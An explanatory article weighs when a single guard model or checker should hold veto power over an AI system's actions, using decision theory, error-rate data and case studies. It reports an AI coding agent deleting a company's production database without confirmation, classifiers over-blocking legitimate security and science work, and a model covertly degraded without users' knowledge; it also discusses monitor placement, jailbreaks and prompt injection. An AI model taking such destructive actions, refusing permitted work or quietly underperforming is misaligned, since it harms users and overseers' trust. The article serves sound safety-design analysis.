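# When a Single Component of an AI System Should Hold Veto Power

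## What does it mean for one component to hold a veto?

Most AI products combine a large language model, which writes the text and chooses the next step, with filters, permission rules and often other models that check its work. One of these parts holds a veto when it can stop a request, an output or an action on its own, even if every other part would allow it. The veto holder is often a guard model (also called a safety classifier), a separate model that checks whether the system should allow an input, output or proposed action. A fixed rule can also hold a veto, and so can a person whose approval the system has to wait for.

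Vetoes have become more important with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools. Agents run commands, edit files and send requests to other firms' servers. Unlike a bad answer, which a user can ignore, a bad action may take effect before anyone reads about it.

### From proposal to execution

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) quotes the company's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the database to "fix" it. The agent did not request confirmation from anyone before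 the deletion.

In the cloud provider Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent one request, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. The server confirmed that the token was valid and immediately ran the deletion. Crane said this took nine seconds. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and Railway later recovered the data.

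One part of this chain technically held a veto, since an invalid token would have stopped the request. But the token check covered only who was asking, and no component was responsible for checking what the request would do.

Google's Chrome browser has a component that can veto actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes an action, such as clicking to add a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposal with the user's stated goal and approves or rejects it. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the raw web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions directly.

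For PocketOS, the equivalent place would have been between the agent's decision to delete and the server's execution of the command. The exact location matters because, as *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) observes, a control can check only the actions that pass through it. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API route that had no delay. Railway has since added one there.

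### Veto, warning, vote and refusal

A component that can observe an action but not prevent it holds no veto, however good its judgment. A log, for example, can record the loss of a database but cannot stop it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, a paper on the theory of computer security, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish the actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

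A component that can only warn does not hold a veto, because the action it warns about can still run. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a checking program that returns one of four verdicts before each action of an agent: allow, warn, block or review. Its formal definition counts an action as executable under both "allow" and "warn", so a warned action runs. "Block" stops the action, and "review" passes it to a person or a second policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both warns and blocks. One component attaches a warning to suspicious text before the agent reads it, and another blocks actions outright (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

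A component holds a veto if its objection alone can block an action, even when every other component approves. Suppose four checkers each estimate the probability that an action is harmful, and the system blocks the action when the average exceeds 0.5. If three report 0.1 and one reports 0.9, the average is 0.3 and the action goes ahead. A majority vote would also allow it, because only one checker objects. A k-of-n rule blocks an action when at least k of n checkers object, so when k = 1, each checker holds a veto. Yang's program, which consults a language model when its fixed rules give an ambiguous result, keeps the more severe of the two findings, so it does not average away a lone objection.

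The main model's own refusal is the hardest of these to tell from a veto, since it too can end a request. Companies train their models to decline harmful tasks, but the component that proposes an action is then also the one that restrains it, so a single lapse defeats both functions. Cursor deleted the database despite a rule against destructive commands without the user's explicit approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that such lapses can be expected because training optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They therefore gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate reviewer whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action should run. The reviewer is still fallible, and it denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases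 of overeager behavior in tests.

### Where a guard can stand, and what follows a block

An input guard checks what enters the system. For a chatbot, that is the user's request, but for an agent, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also includes retrieved data and stored memory, where an attacker may have planted instructions. An output guard checks the system's answers to the user and its calls to tools. It takes more time and computing power than an input guard because it has to wait for the main model's output and process more text. Designers can also check at more points. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guard system for agents that work alone or in groups, intercepts user inputs, the registration of new tools, tool calls, tool results and the agents' responses.

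A component's place in the system determines what its veto can prevent. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an input guard can finish before the main agent starts or run alongside it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first where starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running both at once where speed matters more. According to OpenAI's reference pages, a guard on a tool's result runs after the tool has executed. It can replace the result with a rejection message, but it cannot undo an action such as deleting a database. Input guards also cover only the first agent in a chain, and output guards cover only the agent that gives the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need every tool call checked to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

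When a component blocks a request or action, the system can refuse and tell the user that it will not do it. It can also fall back to a less capable model, which answers the request in place of the stronger one. Alternatively, it can ask the user and pause the run until someone approves or rejects the action, or it can stop the run altogether.

Codex uses several of these in turn. The agent works inside a sandbox, an area with tight limits on what it can touch, and requests approval when it needs to act outside. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex instructs the agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask, as OpenAI's documentation sets out. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

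- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.
- 713 went to the reviewer, which approved them.
- 7 went to the reviewer, which denied them. In four cases the agent continued by a safer route, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

Repeated denials end the run. Claude Code's auto mode, a similar arrangement, returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Seven denials in 10,000 actions is little interference, but the counts do not show how many of the seven were mistakes or whether a harmful action got through among the 713.

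### Wrong blocks and misses

A component with a veto can block a harmless request or action (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured both errors for the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions and found that it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and let through 17 percent of dangerous ones.

The number of mistakes depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests or actions that are harmful. The table below applies Anthropic's two error rates to 10,000 actions. For illustration, it assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful, or ten in total.

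| | Veto holder blocks | Veto holder allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Correct block: about 8 | False negative (miss): about 2 |
| **Harmless action** | False positive (wrong block): about 40 | Correct pass: about 9,950 |

On these numbers, 40 of the 48 blocks, or five in six, stop harmless actions. The classifier wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250, but harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. The 17 percent miss rate is less certain than the figure for wrong blocks, because it is based on just 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions.

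Designers have little control over the base rate, but they choose the threshold, which is the estimated probability of harm above which the veto holder blocks an action. If a guard model rates an action as 20 percent likely to be harmful, the action runs under a threshold of 50 percent but not under one of 10 percent. Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one in both rows, so there are fewer misses but more wrong blocks. To reduce both, designers need a guard that is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or one with better information.

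### A power to stop and nothing else

A veto holder can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it cannot repair the credential mismatch that led the agent to propose the deletion. When Codex recovers from a denial by taking a safer route, the main agent has to find that route, and the reviewer only approves it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider works out the consequences of this limit for mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proves that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that no "bad thing" happens during any run. One example is "Never send a message after reading a file." When the program tries to send a message after reading a file, the monitor has enough information to detect the breach and can stop the program.

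It follows that a monitor which blocks more than it needs to never violates a rule of this kind. Schneider points to the limit case, a policy that permits no execution at all. It satisfies every safety property and is useless. Availability, the requirement that nobody must wait forever for a resource, falls outside the class. However long a user has waited, access might still come at the next step, so no moment arrives at which the monitor could establish a breach. (A version with a fixed maximum waiting time does qualify as a safety property, though Schneider adds that not every safety property has a monitor able to enforce it.)

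A rule against harm in an AI system doesn't account for useful work left undone. A guard model that blocks every action, for example, never misses a harmful one. Adding a veto prevents some harmful actions but also blocks some harmless ones, so someone has to decide separately how much weight to give those mistaken blocks.

### One objection against the rest

The argument for a veto is that one clear objection should be enough to stop a catastrophe. This argument is strongest when the checkers examine different things. *MAS-Guard* runs three checkers. One looks for injected instructions in the user's input, another looks for them in tool results, and the third looks for sensitive actions that the user's intent does not support. If only the third flags a deletion, the other two results are no evidence that the user wanted it, so a majority vote would override the only relevant finding.

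The veto holder also does not have to be the most capable part of the system. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in *The Federalist 73*, in March 1788, when he defended the American president's power to return bills to Congress. He argued that the president did not need to be wiser than the legislators to check them, because the legislature was fallible and haste or faction was unlikely to mislead every branch at the same time on the same measure. The same reasoning applies to Chrome's critic, which has less context than the planner but an easier task, and never reads the pages that might have misled the planner.

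Hamilton also conceded the main objection, that a power to prevent bad laws includes the power to prevent good ones. He still thought the veto, which two thirds of each house could overturn, was worthwhile. He regarded excessive and changeable law-making as the great defect of American government, so he expected that keeping things as they were would usually do more good than harm. His conclusion depends on that premise, which holds well for the PocketOS deletion, where asking the user would have taken about a minute. It holds less well for a system whose users depend on getting an answer, or for an operation that does damage if it stops halfway.

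The case against a veto is that one faulty component can stop the whole system. If a guard model misclassifies a routine command as an attack, the command is blocked even if every other component classifies it as harmless. The risk grows with the length of the task. If the guard model wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 200 harmless actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block. If each wrong block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail because of the guard model's errors. When the agent can try another route instead, as Anthropic arranged for Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to just one retry.

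## When is a veto worth its false alarms?

Whether a veto is worth its false alarms depends on how often it blocks harmful requests, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how much each kind of block matters. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a test for whether to block a single request and a related test for whether to have the veto at all.

### The threshold for one request

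Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm done if the system carries out a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the block does damage only if the request was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

**p > C / (C + H)**

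If a miss does as much harm as a wrong block, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10 percent. If it does 10,000 times as much, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 percent.

At that last ratio, it can be rational to block requests that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 detailed questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, and five of them come from people who intend harm. Any one question has a 99.95 percent chance of being harmless. Blocking them all adds 9,995 C in false alarms but prevents 5 H, which equals 50,000 C. A system's safety margin is the band of requests that its designers choose to block even though they know each one is probably harmless.

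The formula assumes that the guard model can estimate p reliably, and many cannot. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares its safety classifier with seven other open models. One of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught 87.3 percent of harmful requests when allowed to flag up to 10 percent of safe ones, but only 46.6 percent when the limit was 5 percent. Its scores cluster near 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter threshold discards many correct detections. A threshold of 0.01 percent would mean little for such a model.

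Sometimes the action alone does not contain enough information to decide whether to block it. Yang points out that a command to read a stored credential looks the same whether an engineer is debugging or a thief is stealing. A checker that sees only the command has to give both cases the same p, the share of thefts among all such commands. Under the formula, it would then block either all of these commands or none.

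### A cheaper block lowers the threshold

C depends on what the system does after a block. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, whereas a fallback to a less capable model usually leaves them with a somewhat worse answer. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm to the user as a refusal, the threshold for intervening in the pathogen example drops from about 0.01 percent to about 0.001 percent. Wrong blocks then become more frequent, but each does less damage, so one company's fallback rate is not directly comparable with another's refusal rate.

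This calculation assumes that the fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal would. If the weaker model also helps with some harmful requests, H must be reduced to the harm that switching models avoids. If the weaker model does 90 percent of the damage that the stronger one would have done, H falls to a tenth of its original value, and the threshold returns to about 0.01 percent.

The same reasoning applies to agents. C is low in Claude Code, where a wrong block usually means one retry. Yang's program lowers C further by warning or asking for review, instead of blocking, when its language model flags an action. In simulated runs covering 45,000 actions, it never blocked a harmless one outright. But a warning also prevents less harm than a block.

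### Does the veto pay overall?

A designer who cannot rely on the guard model's probabilities can still measure its error rates. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the guard blocks) and f the false-positive rate. For each request that arrives, the veto prevents harm worth b × d × H on average and causes wrong blocks costing (1 − b) × f × C. It is worth having when the benefit is greater than the cost:

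**d / f > (1 − b) × C / (b × H)**

The left side is how many times more likely the guard model is to block a harmful request than a harmless one. The right side depends on the setting. It grows when harmful requests are rare and shrinks when they are very damaging.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and its guard model blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and 0.05 percent of harmless ones. The guard model will stop nine harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. The veto is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through does more than about 56 times as much harm as blocking one harmless request.

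In this example, the veto is clearly worthwhile for a catastrophic harm, even though more than 98 percent of its blocks are wrong. If H is 10,000 times C, the veto prevents 90,000 C of harm and causes 500 C through wrong refusals. If the harm is a rude answer that is about as bad as a wrong refusal, the same guard model does far more damage than good.

The argument comes from computer security, where *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare the event is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who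 tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

Axelsson then considered a small computer installation with about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognize intrusions, limits a detector's usefulness.

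Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A veto holder acts without waiting for an officer, so its false alarms take effect at once and users bear the consequences. The test for a veto therefore needs H and C as well as the share of alarms that are correct.

#### Three corrections to the test

A veto can pass this test and still be too strict. Suppose H is 1,000 times C, and the designers in the example lower the threshold to catch the tenth harmful request, which adds 5,000 wrong blocks. The veto is still better than no veto, since it prevents harm worth 10,000 C and causes losses of 5,500 C. But its net benefit falls from 8,500 C to 4,500 C. The designers therefore have to compare the benefits and losses from each change in the threshold, as well as those from the whole veto.

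The detection rate should also count only harm that nothing else would have stopped. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guard models on harmful requests to Gemma 4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. On one set of 286 requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 31.3 percent of those Gemma refused but only 5.0 percent of those it answered. For another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were almost equal, at 66.0 and 64.7 percent. If the main model in the worked example would have refused six of the nine blocked requests anyway, the guard model adds only three, and H must be more than about 167 times C.

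Finally, designers can raise the base rate by checking fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defenses against impersonation, recommends limiting some checks to high-value decision points for this reason. Claude Code similarly skips its classifier for file reads and edits inside the user's project, but uses it for shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage. If a simple rule could confine the check to a tenth of all requests without missing any harmful ones, the 500 wrong blocks would fall to 50. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a larger share of the harmless requests in that tenth would look dangerous.

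### Errors add up over long tasks

For a chatbot, a false-positive rate describes the risk for one question. An agent faces the same risk at every action the guard model checks. If each harmless action has a probability f of a wrong block and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n actions is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

At Claude Code's false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 harmless actions is 55 percent. The chance passes one half at 173 actions and reaches 98 percent at 1,000. To keep it at 5 percent over 200 actions, designers would need a false-positive rate of about 0.026 percent, roughly a fifteenth of the current one. Yang's program had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent on a test set of 630 actions. At that rate, 200 harmless actions would have a 98.6 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm, though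 the program's false alarms are usually warnings.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A guard model that misreads a command once will probably misread it again when the agent repeats it, so some tasks run into several wrong blocks and others into none. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be one in 16 million. A run of three blocks is therefore good evidence that either the agent keeps trying something dangerous or the classifier keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops relying on its classifier after three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session.

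At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. With an independent 0.4 percent chance of wrongly denying each action, false alarms alone would produce that share if a typical session had only 26 checked actions. But the 10 percent also includes correct denials, so we can't tell from it how many sessions had a wrong one.

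The total loss from accumulated errors again depends on C. Losing two hours' work wastes 720 times as much time as a ten-second retry, and for severe harms the threshold changes by almost exactly the same factor. A threshold that suits an agent able to recover from a denial can therefore be far too low for one that has to stop.

### Who bears the wrong blocks

A particular user's false-positive rate can be far from the average. In the example with 1,000,000 requests, the 500 wrong blocks give an average rate of 0.05 percent. Suppose toxicologists send 1,000 of those requests and receive half of the wrong blocks. They then lose one request in four, while everyone else loses about one in 4,000. A toxicologist who asks five questions has a 76 percent chance of at least one wrong block.

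The veto may still be worthwhile. If half the harmful requests are also about toxicology, the number of wrong blocks for each correct one is the same in that field as elsewhere. But C is unlikely to be the same. Someone who loses one answer a year can ignore it, but someone who loses a quarter of their answers may have to stop using the tool, and their work may be more valuable than the average request. Designers should therefore estimate C and f separately for groups that the guard model is likely to affect.

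Two guard models with the same average refusal rate can also treat such groups differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. It nearly matched the best separate classifier at stopping attacks but flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a difference that the average on WildChat did not show.

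False alarms also depend on a prompt's wording. *NotInject* is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77 percent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 percent of those with three. The rate rose from 0 to 3.54 percent for Qwen3Guard and from 0 to 2.65 percent for Llama Guard 4. The groups are small (3.54 percent is four prompts), so only Granite's increase is large enough to be good evidence of an effect. Security researchers would notice these false alarms first because they use such words every day.

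People choosing software to detect child abuse imagery typically cannot find out how its errors vary with the gender or skin tone of the people shown, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

### Measuring wrong blocks on real traffic

The most relevant false-positive rate is the one measured on requests the system receives in use. In a shadow deployment, a guard model classifies live traffic and the company records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran one on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting December 1, 2025, and their classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of them.

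That figure is the share of all requests flagged, including those flagged correctly, so it slightly overstates the share flagged wrongly. If harmful requests are as rare as one in 100,000, the difference is negligible. A shadow deployment can't show how many harmful requests the component misses, because nobody knows which unflagged requests were harmful. To measure the detection rate, developers need people who deliberately attack the system, or a collection of known harmful requests.

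Anthropic took 10,000 Claude Code tool calls from its own employees' sessions. These calls also come from real work, but employees may use an agent differently from customers. For the same reason, Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations.

Published false-positive rates are often hard to compare. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined six studies of defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Only three gave a usable rate, and each measured it under different conditions.

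### Over-refusal benchmarks

Researchers without access to production traffic use over-refusal benchmarks, which are collections of harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, for example, includes prompts that use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Each harmless prompt that a guard model flags is a false positive.

*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, gives results for its own guard model and several others on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, and on two collections of more ordinary requests. One of these collections, Alpaca, consists mostly of simple instructions. The table shows the percentage of requests each model flagged.

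| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 |
| WildGuard-7B (2024) | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 |
| PGuard (EMA version, Qwen3-8B) | 10.06 | 2.18 | 0.24 | 7.43 |

The ranking depends on the test. WildGuard is the best of the five on XSTest but almost the worst on OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard is the best on OR-Bench but ranks in the middle on XSTest. ShieldGemma, an older guard model from Google, flagged none of the harmless *NotInject* prompts, but *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found "severe over-refusal" in the ShieldGemma series.

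The WildChat figures may overstate the false-positive rate. *PGuard* treats the collection as benign, but logs of real conversations can contain harmful requests, so some of the flags may be correct. The range of 5 to 15 percent is also far above the 0.1 percent to which Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers on the same collection. Much of the gap is probably because their classifiers detect only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas general guard models also flag insults, sexual content and many other things. A veto over a narrow set of severe harms can have a much lower false-positive rate, and H is higher for each harm it covers.

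Other recent results cover a wide range:

- On 1,716 safe requests, many of them deliberately borderline, Ovalle and colleagues found that models flagged between 4.8 and 29.3 percent at their default settings. The highest figure belongs to Qwen3Guard in its strict mode. In its loose mode, the same model flagged 5.9 percent.
- *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted every harmless prompt that failed to get an answer, whether the guard or the main model was responsible. With a guard model of 8 billion parameters, 26 percent of 100 harmless prompts failed, against 8 percent without any guard. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, 35 percent failed.
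- *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80 percent on XSTest for its guard model, Arbiter.
- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured 0.01 to 0.04 percent on answers to mathematics, coding and general knowledge questions.

The gap between SingProbe's result and the others is mostly due to the difficulty of the questions. Over-refusal benchmarks concentrate on cases near the boundary, so they overstate the share of ordinary requests that a guard model would block. They are better for finding out which kinds of harmless request get blocked. A designer who uses an XSTest score as f in the worth-it test will reject vetoes that would be worthwhile in practice, while using a score from mathematics questions will lead to accepting some that aren't.

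### What survives if the numbers are guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows H or the base rate. Axelsson conceded that the probabilities in the original argument were subjective and called for measurements to replace them. Such measurements may never be possible for rare catastrophes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting results across a plausible range of base rates, and designers can treat H the same way.

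Each number in the table below is the harm that the guard model in the worked example prevents, divided by the harm its wrong blocks cause. The veto is worth its false alarms wherever the number is above 1. The guard model detects 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of harmless ones. The middle cell assumes ten harmful requests in a million and an H of 10,000 C. The other cells raise or lower one or both of these guesses by a factor of ten.

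| Harmful requests per million | H = 1,000 C | H = 10,000 C | H = 100,000 C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.8 | 18 | 180 |
| **10** | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |
| **100** | 180 | 1,800 | 18,000 |

The veto is worth its false alarms in all nine cells, but only barely if both guesses were ten times too high. Most blocks are still wrong. Even if 100 requests in a million are harmful, about 85 percent of blocks stop harmless requests.

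The case for giving a veto to a less precise guard model does not withstand large errors in the guesses behind it. Ovalle and colleagues' classifier caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests when limited to flagging 5 percent of safe ones. They built it to help people review logs, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. If it held a veto with the same error rates in the middle case, it would wrongly block about 50,000 requests in a million and prevent 1.6 times as much harm as it caused. If either guess is ten times too high, the veto would do more harm than good. The classifier's false-positive rate may be lower on ordinary traffic than on this difficult test set, so a designer would have to measure it before deciding.

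The exact threshold is also uncertain, since it falls from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent as H rises from 1,000 C to 100,000 C. Errors in the base rate add to the uncertainty. If a guard model's base rate for harmful requests is ten times too high, it will also overestimate p for each suspicious request. Designers can justify choosing between a threshold of about 50 percent and one far below 1 percent, but not between 0.01 and 0.02 percent.

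A large enough H can justify almost any block, so H should include only the harm that the block prevents. If nine out of ten attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, H is a tenth of what it would be if the system were their only source. Designers also have more control over C than over H. Both tests depend on the ratio of H to C, so a fallback that prevents the same harm as a refusal but cuts C to a tenth makes up for an estimate of H that was ten times too high.

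## What happened when a leading model was released with a very cautious veto?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic had to act on guesses about harm and base rates when it released a model to the general public that it considered dangerous in the wrong hands. In April, it had given the first model of that class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. The June model, a successor to Mythos Preview, came with safety classifiers that held an unusually broad veto.

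### The launch

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

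Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

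The effect of a block depended on how people accessed the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's apps switched to Opus automatically, but the API returned a refusal with a reason unless developers had set up a fallback.

### The safety margin as a design choice

Many of the wrong blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made its safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cybersecurity requests:

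| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
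| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow, though some wrong blocks occur |

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of use. Blocking a penetration tester who has a client's permission is a mistake in the ordinary sense, because the work is harmless, but it falls in the second row, where the classifier is working as intended. Anthropic's false-positive figures therefore leave out some of the harmless work that security professionals are blocked from doing.

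Besides the serious harm a miss could do, Anthropic cites jailbreaks as a reason for the margin. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and most unblock only one kind of behavior. If the classifier's boundary lies well outside the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past it reaches only material that is probably harmless. The margin protects less against a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole range of harmful behaviors at once.

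### What users and testers ran into

Security researchers complained within a day. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) quoted one who said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the biology blocks had become a running joke, and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

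The 5 percent figure is the share of sessions with any fallback, whether or not it was warranted. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request would be lower. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5 percent of sessions would mean about one block in 390 requests. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief treated the figure as a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in testing. That experience is compatible with Anthropic's average, because someone who works on software vulnerabilities all day sends far more borderline requests than most users.

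Independent benchmarks showed that the blocks fell unevenly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several testing groups, including Vals AI. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked it second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the rank to 94th.

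The classifiers must have flagged at least 38 percent of these questions, because Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly in Fable's place. These are exam questions, so almost all of those blocks were presumably wrong. Comparing the two scores also shows how much a fallback can help when a block is wrong. A student using Anthropic's app would have received a correct answer to most of the flagged questions, while a developer without a fallback would have received no answer to any of them.

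Counting refusals as failures made almost no difference to Vals AI's overall index (75.14 percent against 74.92). The index's tests of economically useful work contain few questions in the flagged fields. On biology and cybersecurity questions, Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent. Other groups' results fell in between. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, compared with about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents.

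The blocks also made the model hard to evaluate. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Scores could also change whenever Anthropic adjusted the veto, but testing without the classifiers would measure a model that the public could not use.

### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card, which listed altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity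 among the methods. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours, as Goldman (2026) describes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

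Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible. By June 11, it had changed the system card, and flagged requests were to fall back openly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which had allowed the company to release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

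The reasoning is sound but limited. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed and can keep trying until one succeeds. Designers can respond by widening the safety margin around worrying requests, but this blocks more harmless ones. If attackers cannot tell whether a safeguard has triggered, designers can draw the boundary closer to the requests that worry them.

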